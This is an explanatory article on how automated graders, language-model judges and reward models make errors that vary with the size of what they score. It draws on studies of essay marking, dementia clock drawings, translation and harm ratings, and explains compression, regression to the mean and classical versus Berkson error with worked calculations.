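# Correcting automated graders and reward models whose errors depend on the size of what they score

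## Automated graders, trusted labels and errors that depend on size

An automated grader is a program that scores the output of an AI system in place of a person. Developers use graders when there are too many outputs for people to read, such as thousands of answers to a benchmark, millions of samples during training, or every code change that a coding agent proposes in a week. The score is an estimate of something like how good an answer is, how much harm it could do, or what it would cost to fix. Graders' errors are often larger for some outputs than for others. For example, a grader may score minor faults almost correctly but be far off on serious ones.

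Most automated grading uses one of two kinds of grader. The first, a language-model judge, is a general-purpose language model instructed to evaluate something. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe it as a function that takes a criterion (fluency, accuracy, safety), one or more items to assess and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation. People use judges to measure a model's performance, to improve a model by giving it feedback during training, and to label or generate data.

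A reward model is a model that developers train specifically to score. The training data, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person (or another automated grader) preferred. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the recorded preferences under this rule:

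P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If r₁ is two points above r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 is 88%. Developers use these scores to filter training data, to pick the best of several outputs, and to train language models to produce high-scoring outputs, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prediction depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. A raw reward therefore has no unit, and anyone comparing it with minutes or points on a harm scale has to convert it first.

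### Why trusted labels are scarce

A trusted label is an expensive judgment, by an expert or a reliable test, that people use as the reference for the true value. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared deliverables from their own occupation without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so ten thousand would take one expert about five working years. The benchmark's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But two experts still disagreed on nearly three comparisons in ten, which is a reason to be cautious about the labels too. Chehbouni and colleagues raise the same concern, arguing that the human judgments researchers use to validate automated judges often come from vague instructions and shifting definitions.

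Trusted labels can be hard to get for reasons besides cost. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking stand-in measurements at Meta, lists outcomes that take months to mature, rare outcomes, and outcomes that nobody can observe for most of the population. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual compromise, which combines a large set of outputs that have only automated scores with a small set that also has human labels. Both sets are needed because the large one gives a biased answer by itself and the small one is too small to give a precise answer.

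The set of trusted labels can be very small. In the note *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a language-model judge to estimate how long an engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 coding transcripts. It checked the judge against 34 human estimates.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that measuring a grader's consistency is no substitute for checking it against trusted labels. Zhu had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 judge constructed short answers against ten-point checklists whose correct verdicts were known in advance. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts, almost 5% of which were wrong, and 0.523 on the known correct verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how varied the answers were.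 Someone with only the judge's verdicts could not have distinguished this judge from one that made no errors.

### What the gap may depend on

Y is the true value of an output, and S is its proxy score, the number the grader gives it. In practice, a trusted label takes the place of Y. The gap is Y − S, so it is positive when the grader scores too low. For example, if a fault takes 90 minutes to repair and the grader estimated 60, the gap is +30. Many papers use S − Y instead, as Chen and colleagues do, so signs need checking when comparing results.

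A grader's error may depend on the true value of what it scores. For example, a harm grader might score rude remarks correctly but rate instructions for making a poison too mildly, so its error grows with severity. Zhu's judge made this kind of error on a yes-or-no scale. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those that the answer contained.

The gap may also depend on the score. To measure it at a score of 70, we need the average true value of all outputs that the grader scored 70. A grader may be reliable for outputs it scores 10 but not for those it scores 70.

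Errors can also depend on the length of the output, which is distinct from the size of its score or true value. A 600-line code change that renames a variable may take minutes to repair, while a one-line change to how two processes share memory may take a day. A grader that favours length gets both wrong. A correlation between score and length doesn't prove such an error, because longer answers are sometimes better. Testing for it requires checking whether length still affects the score among outputs of equal true value. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, comes close to that test. In comparisons that human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Two of the smaller judges, however, favoured length slightly less than the humans did. For reward models, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of a link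 between score and length, independent of content, from the earliest language-model applications to current ones.

Errors that depend on the score or length need different treatment from errors that depend on the true value, because score and length are available for every output, while the true value is available only for the few with a trusted label. A rule such as "add 20 minutes if the fault is really severe" can't be applied to the rest, so a working correction has to start from the score, the length or something else that is visible. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) estimates the true value from both the score and the response length, and including length improved the ranking of the systems under evaluation.

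### Bias and noise

Among outputs of roughly the same size, the average gap is the bias at that size, and the standard deviation of the gaps measures the noise. Either can change with size while the other stays constant.

A scale with a worn spring has a bias that changes with size. It reads a one-kilogram parcel correctly but always reads a ten-kilogram parcel as nine kilograms. Guesses about the size of a crowd have noise that changes with size. People guess a dinner table of eight almost exactly but miss a crowd of eight thousand by thousands in either direction, even if their guesses average out to about the right number. Statisticians call this uneven noise heteroscedastic. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes it in a model of judging, where an item's observed score is its true quality plus a random error whose variance may differ from item to item.

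Whether noise counts as uneven depends partly on the scale. The METR judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimates. An overestimate by a factor of two is off by ten minutes on a ten-minute task and by three hours on a three-hour task, so the noise in minutes grows with the task. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, the same noise would be even. But the time people spend on repairs is counted in minutes, and an average taken in minutes is affected by the uneven noise.

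Averaging repeated scores from the same grader reduces only the noise that differs from run to run. It leaves the bias and any error that the grader repeats on a particular output. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score student essays at least three times each and found that averaging the repeated scores made them stable but not more accurate. Adding other graders helps only if their mistakes differ. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), combining several models did not improve agreement with human markers, because the models' errors were correlated.

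The table shows three simple forms of bias, without noise, for outputs whose true values are 10, 50 and 90.

| Shape of the bias | Rule | Scores | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | S = Y − 5 | 5, 45, 85 | +5, +5, +5 |
| Proportional error | S = 0.8 × Y | 8, 40, 72 | +2, +10, +18 |
| Compression | S = 20 + 0.6 × Y | 26, 50, 74 | −16, 0, +16 |

All three rules keep the outputs in the correct order and give a correlation of 1 between score and true value, so correlation is a poor test of whether the scores are right. Sunkavalli's judges all had similar correlations with human scores, yet their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Adding 5 corrects the constant offset, and dividing by 0.8 corrects the proportional error. Adding a constant can't correct compression, which scores low cases too high and high cases too low, because any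 constant that reduces the error at one end increases it at the other.

### An invented example: repair times

The following numbers are invented. A grader looks at 10,000 code changes, each with one fault, and estimates how many minutes a developer would need to repair it. Someone then sorts the changes into three bands by score. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the true repair times are known exactly.

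| Band (by score) | Share of changes | Mean score | Mean true value | Mean gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Middle | 15% | 40 | 46 | +6 | 12 |
| High | 5% | 70 | 94 | +24 | 40 |

The means over all 10,000 changes weight each band by its share:

Mean score = 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 70 = 17.5 minutes

True mean = 0.80 × 9 + 0.15 × 46 + 0.05 × 94 = 18.8 minutes

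The grader's average estimate is 1.3 minutes too low, or about 7%, after errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It overestimates the 8,000 changes in the low band by a minute each on average, which adds 8,000 minutes. It underestimates the middle band by 9,000 minutes in total and the high band, which has only 500 changes, by 12,000. The net shortfall is 13,000 minutes over 10,000 changes.

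Adding 1.3 minutes to every score would make the overall average exactly right, but it would raise the overestimate in the low band from 1 minute to 2.3 and leave scores in the high band 22.7 minutes too low. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that a grader is good. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports the same problem in real data, from a comparison of judge scores with workers' ratings. Calibration brought the pooled share of ratings above an acceptance threshold to within 0.1 percentage points of the truth. However, a constant estimate that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well, and the best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

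A similar pattern of gaps also appears in real estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude overestimated the time needed for short software tickets and underestimated it for long ones.

The last column of the table matters as much as the gaps. If the gaps in the high band follow a bell curve, the grader overestimated about a quarter of those faults, even though its scores in that band average 24 minutes too low. Adding 24 minutes to every score in the band removes the bias and reduces the typical error (the root of the mean squared gap) from about 47 minutes to 40.

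### Four uses of a score

How much any of this matters depends on what someone does with the score.

To judge one output, a person needs the average true value among outputs with the same score, and the spread around it. Statisticians write the average as E[Y | S = s], and plotting it against s gives the calibration curve. For a typical high-band fault, the estimate is 94 minutes, give or take 40. An overall correction of 1.3 minutes does not help estimate the value for a single fault.

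The 1.3 is enough to estimate an average over all 10,000 changes. Prediction-powered inference estimates that average by measuring the mean gap between scores and labels on a few trusted labels, then adding it to the mean score. Noise does little harm to an average if the errors are independent. A standard deviation of 40 minutes on one fault shrinks to 1.8 minutes for the mean of 500. Darmon and colleagues caution that a proxy that is accurate on average can still mislead in comparisons if its errors are correlated with what is being compared. If one coding agent produces mostly small faults and another mostly large ones, the 1.3 is the wrong correction for both.

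The priorities reverse when a team uses scores to select an output. If the team keeps the output with the highest score, a constant offset doesn't matter because it leaves the order unchanged, and neither does compression without noise. Uneven noise does matter, because an output can reach the top through a lucky error, and large lucky errors are most likely where the noise is widest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves an extreme case: if the noise is normally distributed and widest at one particular true value, the winner's true value approaches that value as the number of candidates grows. The result may be worse than picking at random.

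Training on a grader's scores changes the mix of outputs the model produces, so a correction measured beforehand may stop fitting. Some methods sample a group of outputs for one prompt and reward each according to how it compares with the rest. A constant offset then cancels out, but *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that noise corrupts the training signal when it is large compared with the true differences inside the group. Suppose two candidate changes would take 90 and 100 minutes to repair, and the grader's errors on them are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 40. The scores would put the two in the right order about 57% of the time, compared with 96% if the standard deviation were 4.

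## Measured errors on weak, strong and severe cases

Most studies that break grader error down by size have found that models compress scores, rating weak work too high and strong work too low. The evidence is strongest for student writing and more mixed for judgments of how serious a fault or harm is. In those judgments, some graders exaggerate differences instead of compressing them, and several studies report agreement in a form that could not show either pattern.

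### University marks

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* covers 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham that staff had already marked as part of a degree. The models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again. The researchers used 153 assignments to pick the best of 27 prompts for each model, then measured accuracy on the other 608. Marks run from 0 to 100, and 70 or more counts as a First, the top degree class.

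| Staff mark | Average error of the machine marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 points too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 and above | 11.9 too low |

For assignments that staff marked 60 to 64, the machine marks were off by 3.8 points on average, ignoring direction. At both ends of the scale they were off by more than 11 points, which is more than the ten-point width of the middle degree classes.

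If the models had used the scale as the staff did, a line fitted through machine marks against staff marks would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT. Two assignments that staff marked ten points apart therefore got machine marks only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The slope of such a line has two ingredients:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of machine marks ÷ standard deviation of staff marks)

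The machine marks had only 46% to 83% of the spread of the staff marks, and their rank correlations with the staff marks were also low, from 0.34 to 0.67. A spread ratio of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.45, for instance, give a slope of 0.27. So the models squeezed the scale to somewhat over half its width, not to a quarter, and they also ranked the assignments differently from staff. Stretching the machine marks would restore their spread but wouldn't change their order.

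Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the staff marks. Each assignment had a single agreed mark, and an earlier study of British psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers as low as 0.47 on some compulsory units. Such errors exaggerate the pattern in the table through regression to the mean, which the next section explains.

The researchers also tried a prompt warning the three models that language models tend to compress marks into the middle of the range, and instructing them to counter this. It improved none of them and made Claude less accurate.

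### Why averaging the models didn't help

Combining the three models failed because they made much the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Random variation between runs does not explain this, because each model's marks barely changed when it marked 165 assignments five times.

Compression, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, explains part of the overlap in the models' errors, since three models that all overrate weak work will mark the same weak assignments too high. The researchers controlled for the staff mark to remove this effect, and the errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. The models therefore also tended to differ from the staff in the same direction on particular assignments, beyond what compression explains.

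The gain from averaging follows from a standard formula. If n graders have the same noise, with standard deviation σ, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, then

standard deviation of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Averaging three graders with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.58σ, a reduction of 42%. With ρ at 0.76, it falls only to 0.92σ, a reduction of 8%. Averaging does not reduce bias that all three share. If three marks are each 12 points too low, so is their average. At Manchester Metropolitan, the root mean squared error was 10.6 points for the best single model and 10.5 for a weighted average of all three. Averaging was still useful because the best model differed between universities, and the average gave nearly the best result without anyone having to choose a model.

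The models' scores agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the staff's scores least. A team that checks one model's scores against another's could easily mistake a shared error for evidence that the scores are correct.

### Harsh raters and essay quality

The word "severity" causes confusion in this literature. In educational testing it means how harshly a rater marks, not how serious a fault is, and Sunkavalli uses it that way. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same tradition to hate speech and treats a rater's severity as a threshold, so a more severe rater flags comments less readily. All the models in that paper were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged more comments.

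Sunkavalli's 2,377 essays came from two public collections: 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 essays in English. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, the most lenient of the twelve judges, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, which gives the 219-point spread mentioned earlier. The judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

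The judges' harshness also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper bounds, again because of regression to the mean. The English essays allowed a fairer test because two raters had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli grouped these essays by the first rater's scores and measured the judges' errors against the second rater's.

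In two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven available judges compressed the scale, scoring weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. The median judge's error shifted with essay quality by 14% of the scale in one set and 27% in the other. A third set showed no compression. In the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the judges were relatively generous to strong essays and hard on weak ones, by about 8% of the scale. Because the same judges erred in opposite directions on different kinds of essay, it is risky to assume either pattern for a new task.

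### Clock drawings

Doctors who suspect dementia sometimes ask a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. A clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 such drawings, about 100 for each score, to several models that accept images.

GPT-5, the most accurate of the models, gave the right score to only 35% of the drawings that deserved 0 and 22% of those that deserved 5. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved 0, and a 4 to 60 of those that deserved 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet moved scores towards the middle even more, and GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on a separate collection of drawings from Thailand.

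A drawing that deserves 0 can't score lower, so any error on it must be upwards. For a fair comparison, the researchers used an image model that faced the same limits and that they had trained on thousands of scored drawings. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is real, but smaller than you would expect from the figures for zeros and fives alone.

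Zhang and colleagues then added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score, to test whether GPT-5 was making errors because it lacked examples. Its accuracy on the fives rose from 22% to 52%. On the zeros it rose only from 35% to 41%, so the model still overrated most of the worst drawings. They also suspected that medical language in the prompt might be making the scoring cautious, but when they removed it, accuracy on the fives fell to 5%.

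GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. The researchers conclude from this that it can give extreme scores but tends not to. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the model can't distinguish a 4 from a 5 without examples. If so, rescaling its scores wouldn't help, because the drawings it scores 5 are no better than many of those it scores 4.

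The researchers' screening rule treats a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. GPT-5's most common errors at the ends of the scale were raising a 0 to 1 and lowering a 5 to 4. Neither moves a score across the cutoff, so these errors would not have changed who screened positive. They would matter more to a doctor following one patient's decline over several years.

### Harm, medical facts and translation errors

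When a grader rates how serious something is, a small mistake in the rating can have a large effect on the score. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025), for example, describes the usual method of scoring translations, in which an annotator marks each error and subtracts 1 point if it is minor, 5 if it is major and 25 if it is critical. Mistaking a minor error for a major one lowers the score by 4 points, while mistaking a major error for a critical one lowers it by 20. Even if a grader confuses neighbouring severity levels equally often at every level, its scores will be noisier for bad translations than for good ones.

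*Beyond Prompts* (2026) distinguishes between missing a major translation error and finding it but rating it too mildly. Evaluators often made the second mistake, marking the right words but grading the error at least two levels below the threshold for a major one. Both models and trained human experts did this, so expert labels may carry the same bias.

One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, erred in the other direction. It reported 6.12 major errors per segment of text, about six times the experts' rate, and only 15.3% of the errors it called major matched real ones. So many false alarms make decent translations look bad. This differs from the exaggeration in Sunkavalli's narrative essays, where the judges spread good and bad work too far apart.

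*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also found exaggeration, in a small check of ratings of how much it matters if a clinical note leaves out a fact. Two models graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral, and where they disagreed the lower grade counted. A clinician then graded the same facts without seeing the models' answers. Of the seven facts the models called critical, the clinician graded four as supporting. The clinician agreed with the models on eleven of the other thirteen. Counting the lower grade should have made the models' grades milder, so the result is suggestive. But with only seven facts, the true rate of exaggeration could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%, and only one clinician did the grading.

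For suicide risk, the errors look balanced at first. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) made 1,350 comparisons between GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot conversations and clinicians' ratings. In 4.5% of these comparisons, GPT-4o gave a milder rating to something a clinician had rated as having high potential for harm. It made the opposite mistake in 3.9%.

Those percentages are shares of all comparisons, most of which had nothing to do with high harm. A rough estimate of the share of high-harm cases that GPT-4o missed is more useful. GPT-4o chose the high-harm rating in about 294 comparisons (21.8%), and 53 of those were overestimates, so it agreed with clinicians in about 241. Adding the 61 cases it underestimated gives roughly 302 high-harm ratings by clinicians, of which GPT-4o missed one in five. (The calculation leaves out comparisons in which either side answered "not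 relevant".) That miss rate is probably too high for a safety check, even though the 61 misses are only 4.5% of all comparisons.

Errors can also depend on the subject. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models and 247 people to rate how harmful 1,580 associations were, such as a link between being Jewish and working in finance. The models underestimated harm in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overestimated it in those about gender. If a test set contains both kinds, the errors can cancel at every level of harm, making the grader look accurate even though it is wrong about most subjects.

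### What agreement statistics miss

Studies of graders usually report one or two measures of agreement. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) shows that a single measure can be badly misleading. It compares the total marks that seven models gave to university students' data science projects with the marks that teaching assistants gave. The table includes four of the seven models.

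| Grader | Correlation with teaching assistants | Average difference (points in 100) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 41.2 lower | 41.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 48.1 lower | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | 10.2 lower | 13.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 6.3 lower | 14.0 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of all seven graders, but its marks were 41 points too low. Someone choosing a grader by average error instead of correlation would pick Gemini 3.8 Flash. Haiku 4.5's marks were closest to the teaching assistants' on average, but had the lowest correlation.

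Part of the offset may come from the set-up, because the models used a slightly different rubric and had no record of whether the students' code ran. The table doesn't show whether Opus took 41 points off weak and strong projects alike. If it did, adding 41 to every mark would make it a good grader.

In a separate test, Alexander planted one fault at a time in copies of a finished project. The rubric gives zero to any project that uses invented data. Six of the seven graders applied this rule, but Haiku 4.5 gave full marks to the copy with invented data, so its small average error did not make it a safe choice for catching serious faults. A wrong main finding in the headline lowered the seven graders' average score by only 3 points, from 95% to 92%, although the rubric spreads its points over 26 items and may not allow a much larger penalty.

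Correlation can't detect such an offset, as the three simple forms of bias showed. It can also miss the uneven errors in the invented example of repair times. If every change in a band gets the band's mean score, the correlation between scores and true repair times is about 0.89. Most teams would be pleased with that, but the grader's estimates are 24 minutes too low for the faults that take longest to repair.

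A low correlation can also mislead. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) reports correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34 between human scores and those of two models, with mean absolute errors under one point out of ten. The human scores ran only from 7 to 10, and such a narrow range can lower the correlation. The narrow range also made small errors easy to achieve, since a grader that gave every answer 8.5 could never be off by more than 1.5 points.

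Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the check of clinical facts, weighted agreement was 0.850 and chance agreement 0.595, so kappa was 0.255 / 0.405, or 0.63, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. But kappa doesn't show whether a grader rates facts too high or too low. If the models had instead moved four of the clinician's seven critical facts down to supporting, and the rest of the table were mirrored in the same way, kappa would still be 0.63, but the models would miss serious omissions rather than cause false alarms.

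Turning a scale into a yes-or-no question hides even more. *MHSafeEval* (2026) has a model rate harm in counselling conversations from 1 to 5, but the two experts who checked it said only whether each conversation was harmful. The researchers counted any rating of 2 or more as harmful, so a model that gave the most dangerous conversations a 2 would have done as well on this check as one that gave them a 5.

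Mean absolute error includes the size of each mistake but not its direction, and common cases dominate it. In the invented example, if the gaps in each band follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 6 minutes over all 10,000 changes but about 37 minutes in the high band. The overall figure mostly reflects the small faults because they make up 80% of the changes.

Some studies count how often a grader comes within one level of the human score. This measure is poorly suited to finding compression because it counts as correct the very errors that compression produces on a short scale. A grader that raised every 0 to 1, lowered every 5 to 4 and got everything else right would score 100%. GPT-5 came within one level on 92% of the clock drawings, about the same as the trained image model's 91%. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots, reports that its panel of model judges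 came within one level of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating. That may well be good enough for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't show how accurately the judges rate the most dangerous answers.

### Reading a plot of error against size

A plot of the gaps shows most of what these numbers leave out. Each output is a point, with its size on the horizontal axis and its gap (true value minus proxy score) on the vertical axis, and a line joins the average gaps in successive bands of size. The line is flat at zero for an unbiased grader, while a flat line above or below zero indicates a constant offset. Compression makes the line rise from below zero, where weak work scores too high, to above zero, where strong work scores too low. Exaggeration makes it fall. Plotting score minus true value instead flips the line upside down. The line's shape can also depend on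 whether "size" means the true value or the score, so it helps to check which one a plot uses.

The scatter around the line matters as much as the line. If the points spread out more toward the right, as they would in the repair example, the noise grows with size. A plot of averages alone will not show this.

The line usually has the fewest data points at its ends. Among 100 code changes picked at random, only about five would come from the high band. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the average of five has a standard error of 18 minutes, so an average gap that is really +24 could easily come out as +5 or +45. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing about 100 drawings for each score instead of selecting drawings without regard to score.

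Steps in the plot may appear because the grader gives some scores much more often than others. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models' scores cluster at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale. When models rated the political leaning of texts, they put 44% to 67% of the texts in the middle category, depending on the scale. If the edge of a band is next to one of these common scores, moving the edge slightly can shift a large share of the outputs into another band and change both averages.

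The choice of who supplies the trusted labels can shift a judge's measured errors across the whole range of cases. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), two experts rated chatbots' replies to people in a mental health crisis. One expert gave the higher rating in 33.2% of cases and the lower in 6.8%. A judge whose ratings fell between theirs would look harsh against that expert's labels and lenient against the other's.

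## Grouping errors by true value or by score gives different answers

A grader can be right on average at every score it gives and still appear to overrate weak work and underrate strong work. Suppose someone corrects the grader in the invented repair-time example by giving every fault the true mean of its band. All 500 faults in the high band then get a score of 94 minutes, which is right on average, but their true repair times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes. If those times follow a bell curve, the longer half average 126 minutes and the shorter half 62. When the faults are grouped by true repair time, the scores are therefore on average 32 minutes too low for the longer repairs and 32 minutes too high for the shorter ones.

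This is an example of regression to the mean. Cases that are extreme on one measure are usually less extreme on a second, imperfectly correlated measure. Students with the best marks on one exam tend to do less well on the next, and those with the worst marks tend to do better, even if nobody's ability has changed. Similarly, outputs with the highest true values tend to have less extreme scores, and outputs with the highest scores tend to have less extreme true values.

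### Two lines through the same points

A straight line can predict the score from the true value, or the true value from the score. Start with the first, and measure both quantities from their means, so that the line is S = b × Y. Its mean squared error is

var(S) − 2b × cov(S, Y) + b² × var(Y)

where var is the variance (the standard deviation squared) and cov is the covariance, the average product of the two deviations from the mean. The error is smallest when b = cov(S, Y) / var(Y). Since the correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, this gives the formula already used for the machine marks:

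slope of score on true value = r × sd(S) / sd(Y)

Swapping S and Y gives the line for the opposite prediction:

slope of true value on score = r × sd(Y) / sd(S)

The slope of true value on score and the slope of score on true value multiply to r², so they can't both be 1 unless the correlation is perfect. If a grader is right on average at every score, the first slope is 1 and the second is r². For the corrected repair-time grader, r is 0.90 and r² is 0.80, so when one fault takes 10 minutes longer than another, its score is only 8 minutes higher on average. Stretching the scores to undo this apparent compression would make them less accurate.

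The effect is much larger when the correlation is low. If a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values and no bias at any score, the slope of score on true value is 0.25, the same as GPT-5.4's slope in the marking study. So a slope of 0.25 alone doesn't show that the scores need stretching.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* also reports that the staff mark alone explained 62% to 69% of the variance in the models' errors. Even for a grader with no bias at any score, the true value explains a share 1 − r² of the error variance, where r is the correlation between the score and the true value. With a correlation of 0.47, about what the average of the three models achieved, that share would be 78%. The reported percentages therefore don't show that the machine marks can be usefully corrected, since predicting the errors this way requires the staff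 mark, and anyone who has the staff mark doesn't need the machine mark.

### Classical and Berkson error

Researchers who study exposure to radiation and pollution distinguish two simple kinds of random error. In classical error, measurements vary around the true value. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* gives the example of repeated readings that vary around one person's true exposure. In Berkson error, the true values vary around the measured one. This happens when researchers assign everyone in a group the group's average exposure, as they might for the inhabitants of an island contaminated by a nuclear accident.

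| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | S = Y + noise | Y = S + noise |
| What the noise is independent of | True value | Score |
| Right on average at | Every true value | Every score |
| Which varies more | Scores | True values |
| Slope of score on true value | 1 | r² |
| Slope of true value on score | r² | 1 |

The corrected repair-time grader has Berkson error because it gives every fault its band's average. Its scores look unbiased when outputs are grouped by score, but not when they are grouped by true value. The reverse is true of a grader with classical error, which looks unbiased when outputs are grouped by true value, even though its highest scores are too high and its lowest too low.

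The correction for classical error is to shrink each score towards the mean by what *Measurement error in time-series analysis* calls the reliability ratio:

reliability ratio = var(Y) / var(S) = var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(noise))

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the true repair times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the ratio is 400 / 500, or 0.8. If their standard deviation is 10 minutes, the ratio is 100 / 200, or 0.5. The grader is equally noisy in both cases, but the right correction differs because the mix of faults differs. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* makes the related point that an ideal meter with classical error would work equally well in any population, since its reading for one person doesn't depend on anyone else.

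Berkson error is more likely in a grader that uses information about the typical output. When the evidence about an essay is weak, a mark near the average has a smaller expected error than an extreme one, so it is sensible for an uncertain grader to compress its marks somewhat. In the marking study, telling the models how staff marks were usually distributed reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a point each, but did not help GPT.

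### Stretching or shrinking the machine marks

The marking study's figures show how misleading apparent compression can be. The researchers calculated how far they would have to stretch the weighted average of the three models' marks to match the spread of the staff marks. Each stretch factor is sd(Y) / sd(S), so multiplying it by the correlation between machine and staff marks gives the slope of true value on score, with staff marks standing in for true values.

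| University | Stretch factor | Rank correlation | Slope of machine mark on staff mark | Slope of staff mark on machine mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 2.11 | 0.678 | 0.32 | 1.43 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 1.91 | 0.390 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Nottingham | 1.42 | 0.481 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The machine marks look compressed at all three universities in the fourth column. But the least-squares correction, which uses the slope in the last column, stretches the marks at Cambridge and shrinks them at the other two. At Manchester Metropolitan, a machine mark 10 points above average predicts a staff mark only about 7 points above average, whereas matching the spread would give a corrected mark 19 points above average.

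The paper doesn't report the slopes in the last two columns. They combine its stretch factors from the calibration assignments with rank correlations from the test assignments, although the formula requires linear correlations.

A check against the published errors suggests that this does little harm. With k for sd(S) / sd(Y), and after removing the average bias, the root mean squared error under each treatment should be:

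marks left alone: sd(Y) × √(1 + k² − 2kr)

marks stretched to match the staff's spread: sd(Y) × √(2 × (1 − r))

least-squares correction: sd(Y) × √(1 − r²)

| University | Left alone | Stretched to match | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 10.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| Nottingham | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

The published errors and biases imply 6.9, 10.1 and 6.3 points for uncorrected marks, close to the values in the first column. The Cambridge slope is the least certain because its stretch factor comes from only 27 assignments, none with a Third-class mark. A ratio of spreads from a sample this small has a standard error of about 14%. The factor would have to be about 30% lower for the slope to fall below 1, so the Cambridge marks probably do need stretching.

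The researchers tried matching the spread. Compared with adding a constant to every mark, this raised the mean absolute error of the weighted average by 1.15 points across the three universities. But it also raised weighted kappa by 0.043, so a team judging it by kappa alone would have adopted it. The least-squares correction should reduce the error, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points, because a straight-line correction can't do much for marks that correlate so weakly with the staff's.

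### Noise in the trusted labels

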